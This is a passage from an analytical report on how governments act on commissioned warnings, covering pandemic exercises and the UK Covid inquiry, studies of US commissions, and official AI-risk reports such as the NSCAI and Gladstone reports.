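By August 2017 the head of emergency planning, Katharine Hammond, had warned that the health department had not committed enough staff to the program. Late in 2018 officials moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet for a year, and the subcommittee never met again. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. The government had drafted an emergency law and done some work on managing deaths, but had not finished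 planning extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the board had already missed its deadline when its staff moved to Yellowhammer. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" because the government had recruited 15,000 extra staff. The extra staff may have helped the response, but the work on Cygnus remained unfinished.

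Cygnus reached step 3, partial adoption, on the scale used here, and it does not count as shelved because it led to a new standing board. This rating overstates the uptake. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. At least in the mind of the responsible minister, the board had taken the place of the remedy.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held eight months earlier, had been closer to what happened in 2020. Officials imagined three patients arriving in England with MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, and the outbreak growing to 50 confirmed cases and 650 contacts. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for scaling up testing, a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled MERS in 2015, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. Nobody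 finished the quarantine plan or produced the briefing paper, and expense cannot explain the missing paper because it would have cost almost nothing. The association that represents English councils did not learn about Alice until the autumn of 2022.

### Three warnings in 2019

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American outbreak was in Chicago. The planners projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. Officials from 12 states and more than a dozen federal agencies took part in the final exercise.

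The organizers' draft report, dated October 2019, was not for publication, but *The New York Times* printed it the following March. The organizers had found that the department lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead a national response, that states did not know which federal agency to ask for supplies, and that American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs. The first American Covid-19 case came about three months after the draft, which left little time to fix these problems. Leadership was also confused during the real pandemic. The health secretary led the response in January 2020, the vice president took over in February, and the federal disaster agency took charge of operations in March.

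In September 2019 the Council of Economic Advisers, whose cost estimates had helped the case for the Montreal Protocol, published *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation*. The National Security Council had requested the study, according to *The New York Times*. The economists estimated that a flu pandemic could kill half a million Americans and cost the country between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion. Like Bush, they recommended replacing egg-based vaccine production with faster methods.

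Three influenza pandemics occurred in the twentieth century, which suggests a chance of about 3 percent a year. At that rate, even the economists' lowest estimate means an average loss of about $12 billion a year, twice what Congress had granted Bush in total. President Donald Trump signed an order that month creating a task force to modernize flu vaccines but provided no new budget for it, so the economists got only a small part of what they wanted. The warning also had limited influence within the council itself. In February 2020 its acting chairman, Tomas Philipson, told reporters that he did not think the coronavirus was as big a threat as people were making out.

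The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its chairs were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, and Elhadj As Sy, head of the Red Cross federation. *A World at Risk* (2019), the board's first report, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It called for seven actions, including national preparedness budgets, more aid for poor countries and stronger coordination by the United Nations, with progress indicators for September 2020. A year later the board reported that governments had failed to invest enough. The warning had been addressed to every head of government, so no particular official had to answer it.

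None of these warnings included a date for the next pandemic, and none could have, so ministers could not test them by waiting. Exercises, however, let officials check at any time whether their plans would work. The British and US governments had failed such tests before Covid, in Cygnus and Crimson Contagion respectively, and neither repaired the faults and then repeated the test.

### Imperial College's comparison of March 16, 2020

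Once Covid-19 was spreading in Britain, ministers had to choose a policy within days. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published a comparison of the government's options. The team adapted a simulation it had built years earlier for influenza planning. Each person in the simulation has a household, may have a school or workplace, and can infect the people they meet there. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that about 0.9 percent of infected people would die.

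| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | About 510,000 | About 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate people with symptoms, quarantine their households, keep people over 70 away from others | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: reduce contact across the whole population, isolate people with symptoms, and either quarantine households or close schools, or both | Far fewer | Possibly within capacity while the measures lasted |

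The researchers also warned that the country might have to keep suppression measures in place for most of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later, to stop the epidemic from returning.

The estimate of half a million deaths was not new. Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*, a Reuters investigation, describes a paper that the government's own modeling committee wrote on March 2. The committee thought that up to four-fifths of the population might catch the virus if nobody restrained it, and that one in a hundred of those infected might die. If $N$ is the population, $a$ the share infected and $f$ the share of infected people who die, the number of deaths is

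$$D = N\,a\,f = 66{,}000{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.01 \approx 530{,}000.$$

The committee gave the two percentages but did not multiply them. Ferguson's team gave the product and compared it with the projected results of the policy ministers were then following and of a stricter one. The economists who advised Reagan on ozone had done much the same in 1987. In both cases officials already had to choose between policies and did not need persuading to take up the subject.

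### Did the model change the policy?

On March 12 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week. On March 16 he asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on March 23 he ordered the public to stay at home. Many journalists credited Ferguson's team with the change.

The publication cannot have caused the restrictions of March 16, because Johnson announced them the same day. But officials had seen some of the group's work earlier. On March 10 Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in Johnson's office, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). Counsel to the inquiry said that Ferguson was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. Officials had other evidence too. By March 13, Italy had already locked down, and officials knew that Britain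 had several times more cases than they had thought and that the virus might overwhelm hospitals even if its spread was slowed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, gives a different account, in which people in Johnson's office forced the change of policy and the scientists followed. When the inquiry published its second report in November 2025, the BBC reported his complaint that the experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions early in 2020. He said they had advised against serious restrictions and expected the population to reach herd immunity by September. Hallett rejects criticism of the lockdown and concludes that all four UK governments received clear and compelling advice to impose it.

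Part of this disagreement is about dates. Cummings is mainly describing the advice before the middle of March, while Hallett's conclusion concerns the decision of March 23, and the advice changed between the two. But Hallett also blames ministers for moving slowly after the danger was clear, which Cummings's account makes harder to explain. In June 2020, in messages that appear in the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*, Johnson complained that scientists who now said lockdown should have come earlier had not made their worries public at the time. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, replied that there was "too much enthusiasm for the camera".

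Tama's test of a report's influence is whether officials would have acted without it, and the Imperial paper has not been shown to pass. Case numbers, Italian hospitals, other models and Johnson's staff all pointed the same way within a few days. The paper's clearest contribution was to show that the existing policy would still lead to about a quarter of a million deaths, which made the policy hard to defend once the figures were public.

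### How much did a week cost?

The inquiry concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier, and that doing so would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48 percent, by July 1, 2020. That reduction implies that the delay about doubled deaths, but a rough calculation gives a larger effect. Deaths in a wave are roughly proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown starts. If infections double every $d$ days, a week's delay multiplies them by $2^{7/d}$. Later estimates put the doubling time in mid-March at three or four days, so a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by between three and five.

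In the model behind the figure, the voluntary measures of March 16 must therefore have slowed the epidemic considerably. Some statisticians estimate from dates of death that infections had already begun to fall before March 23. If so, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives than the inquiry estimates.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the inquiry had conveyed too much certainty by stating that modeling "has established" the reduction. Connah replied for the inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the regulator was not disputing its conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns.

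The projection of 510,000 deaths also cannot be checked, because the team assumed that nobody would change their behavior, and people did. This is another case of the preparedness paradox, though a weaker one than the year 2000 problem. More than 225,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 by June 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines. That toll shows that the virus was not harmless, though it does not confirm the projection.

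### Influenza planning, groupthink and divided responsibility

Hallett concluded in her first report that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza and did not adequately address how to prevent a virus from spreading. Britain had specialist beds and contact tracers for a few cases of a dangerous new disease, and plans for coping with a flu pandemic that it did not expect to stop. It had nothing in place for a disease that spread widely but might be stopped. No exercise tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

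The mild pandemic of 2009 encouraged complacency, as did an international index that ranked Britain second in the world for health security in 2019. Public Health England reassured Hancock, and *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that Hancock in turn misled the prime minister's office about how well his department could cope. The department's top official, Chris Wormald, did not correct him.

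Many witnesses, including David Cameron and Jeremy Hunt, attributed the mistakes to groupthink, the tendency of group members to settle on one view and stop questioning it. Two rejected this explanation. One of them, the historian Claas Kirchhelle, argued that people had known about the weaknesses for years and that official memory was selective. The two explanations call for different remedies. A government that didn't notice a problem needs outsiders to challenge its assumptions, while one that noticed and did nothing needs deadlines and someone accountable for meeting them. Hallett recommended regular "red teams" to provide the outside challenge. Groupthink fits the neglect of coronaviruses quite well but fits Cygnus badly, because the participants had written the weaknesses down.

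Commissioning advice gave scientists a reader in government, but it also let the government leave out the most important question. The health department's requests filled the agenda of the committee on new respiratory viruses. Peter Horby, its chairman from 2018, said nobody expected or encouraged members to consider anything else. The head of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked his members to plan for pandemics other than influenza. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chairman of the respiratory virus committee, defended this arrangement, saying a government committee should keep to its brief. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, thought advisers should spend about 80 percent of their time on the government's questions and 20 percent on their own, and Hallett agreed.

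Responsibility was spread across so many bodies that lawyers at the hearings called the inquiry's charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". At the border alone, Public Health England, the Border Force, the animal health agency, local councils and the health service all had duties, and no document explained how they should work together. Hallett recommended abolishing the system in which one department leads on each kind of emergency. She wanted a cabinet committee under the leader or deputy leader of each government, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and published action plans within six months of each exercise. She said the most important of her ten recommendations was an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

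### South Korea, Taiwan and Canada

Governments that had recently faced a coronavirus outbreak were better prepared. In 2015, MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38, and officials quarantined about 17,000. Afterward the government raised the status of its disease control agency, expanded isolation beds and laboratories, and allowed new tests to be approved quickly in an emergency. On December 17, 2019, the agency's experts rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. In late January they asked companies to make tests, and regulators approved the first on February 4, 2020.

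Taiwan had built a national command center after SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003. Its officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and traced and quarantined people who might have been exposed. In 2020, Covid-19 killed seven people in Taiwan, about 900 in South Korea and more than 70,000 in the UK. Taiwan and South Korea had most of their deaths in 2022, when a more contagious variant spread, but by then vaccines were available.

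Officials in Taiwan and South Korea had acted on a warning that came as an outbreak at home. British officials had read about the same outbreaks and planned a briefing paper on one of them, but only four people had caught SARS in the UK and none had died of it. Geography and politics may also explain part of the contrast. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Britain is also an island and did not try border controls early. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments also used phone records and other personal data to trace contacts, to an extent that British voters might not have accepted.

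SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and the federal health minister commissioned a committee under the physician David Naylor. The committee recommended a national public health agency, which the government created within a year. Ontario bought about 55 million respirator masks for the next outbreak, then let most of them expire without replacing them. An outbreak at home seems to help a government pass laws and found agencies, but it does not guarantee that anyone will maintain its stockpiles 15 years later.

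### What governments funded, cut and agreed in 2025 and 2026

In their January 2025 response to Hallett's first report, Britain's ministers accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that they agreed with most of her proposals but declined to create the independent body. In July they promised £1 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories. That autumn the government ran Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise that lasted several weeks and covered more than influenza, the subject of earlier rehearsals.

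The government now reports its progress in public, which it did not do after Cygnus. By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) had marked as closed one recommendation, to publish regular reports about preparedness. In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) answered the second report's 19 recommendations, on matters such as how ministers make decisions in an emergency. A dashboard tracks these commitments. Hancock's experience with the Readiness Board is a reason to check the test and tracing capacity itself, not only its status on the dashboard.

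In 2025 the most durable part of the United States' 2005 strategy came under pressure. In May the health department canceled a contract with Moderna, worth about $590 million, for a bird flu vaccine. In August it wound down 22 BARDA projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein, and companies can design them within days of learning a virus's genetic code. The economists had asked for that speed in 2019. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a view most vaccine scientists reject, and put $500 million into an older technology that uses whole killed viruses. The White House pandemic office that Congress had ordered in 2022 had almost no staff by the middle of 2025. Trump also withdrew the country from the WHO, effective January 2026.

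Other governments moved toward a treaty. In 2020 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, asked for an independent review of the response to Covid-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the review and in May 2021 recommended a convention on pandemics within six months. Negotiations began in February 2022, and the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions.

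The agreement commits members to strengthen surveillance, prepare their health systems and share technology. It expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Under its most disputed provision, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses, and in return participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Rich countries with drug companies and poorer countries with virus samples could not agree on the terms, so the Assembly left them to an annex and gave negotiators until May 2026 to present it. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

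## What studies of many commissions and warnings have found

Most of the warnings described so far are famous, often because a disaster followed or a government acted on them. The many forgotten reports might show a different pattern. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 170 commissions created by Congress since 1989, not including those appointed by presidents. The American political scientists Thomas Wolanin, Amy Zegart and Jordan Tama traced what became of larger groups of reports.

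| Author | Reports studied | What counted as influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanin | 99 presidential commissions, 1945 to 1973 | The government carried out at least one major recommendation | 58 percent of commissions |
| Zegart | 12 reports on intelligence and counterterrorism, 1991 to 2001 | Agencies fully carried out a recommendation about intelligence before September 11, 2001 | 35 of 340 recommendations, about 10 percent |
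| Tama | 51 national security commissions, 1981 to 2006 | The government adopted the main proposals, at least in part, within two years; participants also rated each commission's influence from 1 to 5 | Median rating of 2.95 |

### How often governments act

Later writers have reported Wolanin's result in three different ways. Hagenstein's *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (1977) reports that presidents supported major recommendations from 68 percent of the commissions, and that the government carried out major recommendations from 58 percent. Tama puts the second figure at roughly half. Moore's *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission* (1985), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that more than two-thirds of the commissions had a principal recommendation adopted. Moore probably mistook the figure for presidential support for the adoption figure.

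Wolanin's 58 percent and Zegart's 10 percent look contradictory, but they measure different things. Suppose a government carries out each recommendation with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it carries out at least one of a commission's $n$ recommendations is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Zegart's 12 reports contained about 28 recommendations on intelligence each. If each recommendation independently has a 10 percent chance of being carried out, a report with 28 recommendations has a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a report with eight has a 57 percent chance. So even if a government ignored nine proposals in ten, most commissions could still point to at least one success. Zegart also found that most of the 35 recommendations that agencies carried out only asked for more study.

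Neither figure shows that the commissions caused the changes. Hagenstein cites the journalist Elizabeth Drew's list of eight reasons for appointing a commission, which begins with getting distinguished men to bless something the president wants to do anyway. Moore reports that Congress passed more than 80 percent of the legislation that presidents proposed based on commission reports, compared with 46 percent of all their domestic proposals. But presidents chose which recommendations to send to Congress, and they may have chosen the ones likely to pass.

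Counting adopted recommendations can also miss effects. President Truman's Committee on Civil Rights made proposals in the 1940s that Congress enacted nearly twenty years later, too late to count under a two-year limit. Wolanin thought Johnson's automation commission had helped to calm the public. He noted that by 1968 the main federation of American labor unions accepted that technological change was inevitable and usually desirable. The automation report counts as shelved on the scale used here, but it may have achieved what Johnson most wanted.

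### What politicians want from a commission

Wolanin ranked presidents' purposes for commissions by frequency. Working out a policy was the most common, and avoiding a difficult issue was the least common. Zegart, who studied twenty years of presidential commissions, was more cynical. In KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010), she calls them "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but says they have tremendous political value. She does not think delay is always a bad motive, since a president has too many problems to give each one enough time.

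Researchers know more about why British ministers appoint inquiries than about what happens afterwards. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a statistical study of British crises, traces the decision partly to how much blame ministers expect, so inquiries are not a random sample of things that went wrong. In 2017 the Institute for Government counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. Ministers may have acted on the other 62, but hardly anyone checked. One inquiry's count of adopted recommendations, mentioned earlier, is among the few British figures on what happened after an inquiry.

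### Crisis, unanimity and who did the appointing

Tama divided his 51 commissions into *crisis commissions*, which followed a disaster or scandal, and *agenda commissions*, which politicians created at quieter times to advance a policy. After controlling for other differences, he found that crisis commissions had more influence. Commissions with narrow mandates and those created by the executive branch also had more influence. Agenda commissions are the closest match in his sample to the commissioned warnings in this report, because they usually report before the harm occurs. On his evidence, most such warnings about national security change little unless something goes wrong.

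Tama's ratings come from interviews with 209 commissioners, staff members and officials. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of his book, gives the scores and criticizes them. The September 11 commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. Each commission's score drew on two to 20 interviews, with a median of six. A 2000 commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although a year and a half later the government had adopted none of its main proposals. The Aspin–Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, but one reviewer, Loch Johnson, argued that it had quietly brought about several changes, including publication of the total intelligence budget. Johnson was not neutral, since he had worked for that commission, but some of Tama's interviewees had similar loyalties.

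The effect of unanimity is harder to assess. Tama argues that when commission members from both parties unanimously support a proposal, politicians see it as sound and safe to support. But more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, including many with little influence, so unanimity is at best one of several conditions for influence. The survey experiments by Miller and Reeves found that using a commission did not raise public approval, though they tested only President Obama, according to The Conversation's *Biden's Supreme Court commission probably won't sway public opinion*. If unanimity helps, it probably does so by persuading legislators rather than voters.

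Tama's best evidence that it matters who appoints a commission comes from two panels created after the bombing of two American embassies in Africa in August 1998. The State Department's panel, under the retired admiral William Crowe, led to a large increase in spending on embassy security. The Bremer commission, which Congress created, produced no reform. Crowe's panel had to examine only embassy security, while Bremer's had to consider terrorism policy as a whole, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who appointed a panel from the effect of its mandate. The September 11 commission did lead to reform, although Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Its members kept lobbying for their proposals after it closed.

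A crisis can also make a commission look more influential than it was. Congress would surely have changed something after September 11 even without the 9/11 Commission's report. Most commission proposals are not new, as Tama acknowledges, and officials had discussed a director of national intelligence since at least 1971. The commission probably influenced which change Congress chose and made it easier for members of both parties to vote for it.

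### The Hart–Rudman warning

In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, warned that terrorists were likely to attack Americans on American soil within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. *The New York Times* published no articles about the warning, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to be briefed.

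After September 11, journalists rediscovered the report. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had shown little interest in the agency before, called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, combining 22 organizations with about 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission. The case is a good test of timing because the report's text did not change between January and October.

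The government already accepted the danger but shelved the commission's remedy. Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) shows that the director of central intelligence had named terrorism as a major danger in every public assessment since 1994. In February 2001 he told Congress that it was the greatest single threat to the country. William Cohen, then defense secretary, had predicted in *The Washington Post* in 1999 that there would be an attack on American soil.

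Hindsight also makes the report look more precise than it was. It gave no perpetrator, target or method, and nobody could have called the warning wrong before 2026. Its 50 recommendations covered much more than terrorism. In a sentence that few people quote, the commissioners wrote that weaknesses in American science and education were a greater threat than any conventional war they could foresee. The fact that the September 11 attack happened does not show that the proposed agency would have prevented it.

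Zegart answered the charge that she was judging with hindsight in a blog post, *9/11* (2007). She had traced all 340 recommendations on intelligence in 12 reports, and 84 percent of them concerned four weaknesses, such as poor information sharing, that official investigators later blamed for the failure to stop the attacks. Agencies took no action on 268. This is good evidence that reformers knew about the weaknesses in advance, but weaker evidence that fixing them would have stopped the hijackers. Her critics in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* point out that the agencies gave accurate strategic warning without being reorganized. Her sample also covers a decade without a crisis large enough to force reform, and three of the 12 reports came from private research institutes. Tama thinks this period and her stricter test of full implementation explain most of the difference between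 his conclusions and hers.

### Warnings of war

Governments receive warnings of coming wars from their own analysts and diplomats, and from charities and journalists. In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat these warnings as attempts to persuade and examine why officials notice, believe or act on some of them. They argue that much depends on whether the recipients already know and trust the source, and whether the warning comes with an action they could feasibly take. They reject the usual explanation that leaders simply lack political will.

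The evidence comes from detailed case studies, so it cannot provide a success rate. Wars that broke out also attract more research than wars that observers wrongly expected. Rwanda shows that a trusted source and a feasible action may not be enough to prompt a response. On January 11, 1994, about three months before the genocide began, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force there, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. He planned to seize the weapons within days. His superiors forbade the raid because they thought it exceeded his mandate. The UN had recently lost many peacekeepers in Somalia, which probably made the raid look much riskier to them than to Dallaire.

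### How many warnings were false alarms

The studies above are mostly about whether governments ignored good advice. Critics of precaution worry about the opposite mistake, acting on warnings that turn out to be wrong. For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They agreed that only four were false alarms: the 1976 swine flu campaign, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American corn. In the rest, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or the government had never regulated in response.

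Four out of 88 is about 5 percent, but this is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, and nobody knows how many warnings they came from. The review also did not count unsettled cases as false alarms, although a government may have spent money on one for decades. The agency favored precaution and had published an earlier volume of ignored warnings. Still, the review shows that many well-known examples of overreaction turn out to be wrong when examined closely, and that the count depends largely on how a researcher defines a false alarm.

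### Whether a shock leads to an international agreement

AI governance researchers have compared disasters in several studies to learn whether an accident would lead governments to cooperate. They call such an accident a *warning shot*, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger seem real.

The Option Space, a newsletter, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released very little radiation, other governments treated it as an American problem, and it led to no treaty. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could work through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had experts and lawyers and included the Soviet Union as a member. The newsletter lists five conditions for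 an agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready remedy.

Chatham House, a London research institute, examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and Covid-19. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to computer attacks, but hardly any international rules followed. The institute attributes the differences to how leaders frame the crisis, who has legitimate authority, whether established procedures for coordination exist, and whether the main participants' incentives align.

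Both lists are plausible, but five conditions drawn from four main cases, or four factors drawn from three, will fit almost any result. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they judged which conditions had been present. Covid-19 had an established institution in the World Health Organization, and the 2011 Fukushima accident had a clear cause and the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet Fukushima led only to a voluntary action plan, perhaps partly because the treaties of 1986 already required governments to warn each other.

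These comparisons also tend to give shocks too much credit. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of 12 events, counts the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, although governments signed it before British scientists published the discovery. The Option Space says that DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs before it supported regulation, but the company was still years from selling any when it announced its support in 1986.

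AI Impacts chose events that activists had used to campaign for new policies, so its list cannot show how often disasters lead to no policy change. The list does suggest that the size of the harm is a poor guide to whether policy will change. AI Impacts linked the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody, to Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops, but found no significant policy change from the suspicion that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

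### Evidence on timing, channel, framing and falsifiability

Timing is the best-supported explanation. Tama compared commissions with and without a crisis while controlling for other differences, and the response to the Hart–Rudman report can be compared before and after the September 11 attacks. Zegart found a low adoption rate for recommendations in the 1990s, which fits this explanation but does not independently confirm it, because Tama's sample includes several of the same commissions.

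There is moderate evidence that a report's influence depends on who receives it. Reports to the executive branch influenced policy more than reports to Congress, but presidents may appoint commissions on subjects where they already want to act. Tama also concluded, from his case studies rather than his statistics, that a proposal needs a champion inside the government, such as Lieberman.

The evidence on framing comes mostly from individual cases. Meyer and his colleagues found that it helps when a warning comes with a feasible action, and Chatham House thinks that leaders respond differently when they see a shared crisis instead of an isolated failure. One of Tama's reviewers noted that Tama had not measured framing directly. Tama replied that his data did not clearly show that commissions with fewer recommendations had more influence, though journalists and legislators rarely discussed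 more than a handful of a commission's recommendations.

None of these researchers recorded whether each report gave a date, a quantity or an interim test, so their samples cannot show whether a warning that officials can check is more likely to succeed. Someone who did not know which reports governments had acted on could fairly easily go back and record this.

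## Official reports on AI risk and what governments did with them, 2021 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2024 the US Congress, the State Department, the British government, the United Nations and the governor of California each asked experts to report on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the harms they described have not happened, or have happened only on a small scale, so it is too early to say whether the warnings were right. It is easier to establish what governments did next than to show that they did it because of the reports, since AI was constantly in the news and many other people were asking for the same things.

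### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in its annual defense act in August 2018. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the commission had to consider the risks of military AI, the ethics of using AI for defense, and ways to share training data. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The commission sent its final report to Congress and President Joe Biden on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

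The US National Security Commission on AI warned mainly about China. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners considered it the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten American technological dominance, and with it American economic and military power. Inside Defense noted that they discussed most subjects in terms of that competition. According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, they wanted the United States to be "AI-ready by 2025". They asked for $40 billion to expand AI research, which they called a "modest down payment", and wanted the armed forces to use AI in their regular operations. They also supported developing autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorized their use and followed international law.

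The commission influenced Congress before finishing its work. It published interim reports in 2019 and 2020, and Congress adopted some of their recommendations in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out. The act became law two months before the final report. A former spokesperson for the commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the act, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. She had an interest in a high number, but anyone can check it against the text. The same article credits the commission with more than 190 laws in 2021 alone, which cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The figure may count bills or separate provisions.

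The defense act gave the commission an unusually good way to get its recommendations into law, because Congress passes one every year and a commission that publishes in stages can offer lawmakers new proposals each time. Representative Elise Stefanik, who had introduced the bill to create the commission, and Representative Jim Langevin tried to put more of its recommendations into the next year's act, according to MeriTalk.

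The largest measures are harder to credit to the commission. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion to support the American chip industry, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The commissioners had recommended subsidies and tighter controls, but senators had introduced a subsidy bill in June 2020, and trade officials were already restricting what the Chinese company Huawei could buy. The commissioners also wanted federal spending on AI research outside defense to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, but it has remained far below that. The report fits best at step 3, partial adoption.

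Five years later, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN-appointed expert group. The commissioners may have overestimated how quickly China would catch up, or the chip controls they supported may have slowed it.

### The Gladstone report

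The State Department commissioned its report from Gladstone AI in the fall of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before to brief officials on AI safety. The firm spoke to more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at the leading AI companies and national security officials in several countries, according to VentureBeat. It delivered the report in February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

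In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it. They wrote that, in the worst case, the most advanced systems could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The headline *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* repeated "extinction-level".

According to Claims Journal (2024), they proposed that the government first set interim safeguards, including export controls on the supplies needed to build advanced AI, and use the time gained to build up its own expertise and basic oversight. Congress would then create a regulatory agency, and finally the United States would try to extend the same rules to other countries. The report compared options partly by "breakout timelines", meaning how long a newcomer would need to train a system from scratch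 that matched the most advanced ones. It argued that the industry could not deal with the risks by regulating itself, according to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*.

The first page has a disclaimer that the report does not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. Congress did not create the agency, and the department did not adopt the plan, so the report counts as shelved. Some later policies resemble parts of it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration withdrew the controls that May. Trump's July 2025 plan mostly concerned removing regulations, but AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures. These similarities are weak evidence that the report influenced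 policy, because many other advisers were proposing the same measures.

Both Schmidt's commission and Gladstone described AI as a national security problem, so that framing cannot explain why Congress used one report and the State Department shelved the other. The commissioners mostly asked the government to spend money and buy technology, while Gladstone wanted it to restrict a growing industry. The commissioners were also better known. Biden had issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, so by the time Gladstone reported, the White House could say it was already acting. With so many differences between two cases, nobody can say how much each one mattered. But Gladstone reported to the State Department, which handles foreign policy and has no power to create a domestic regulator, and its central proposal could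 have failed for that reason alone.

### The International AI Safety Report

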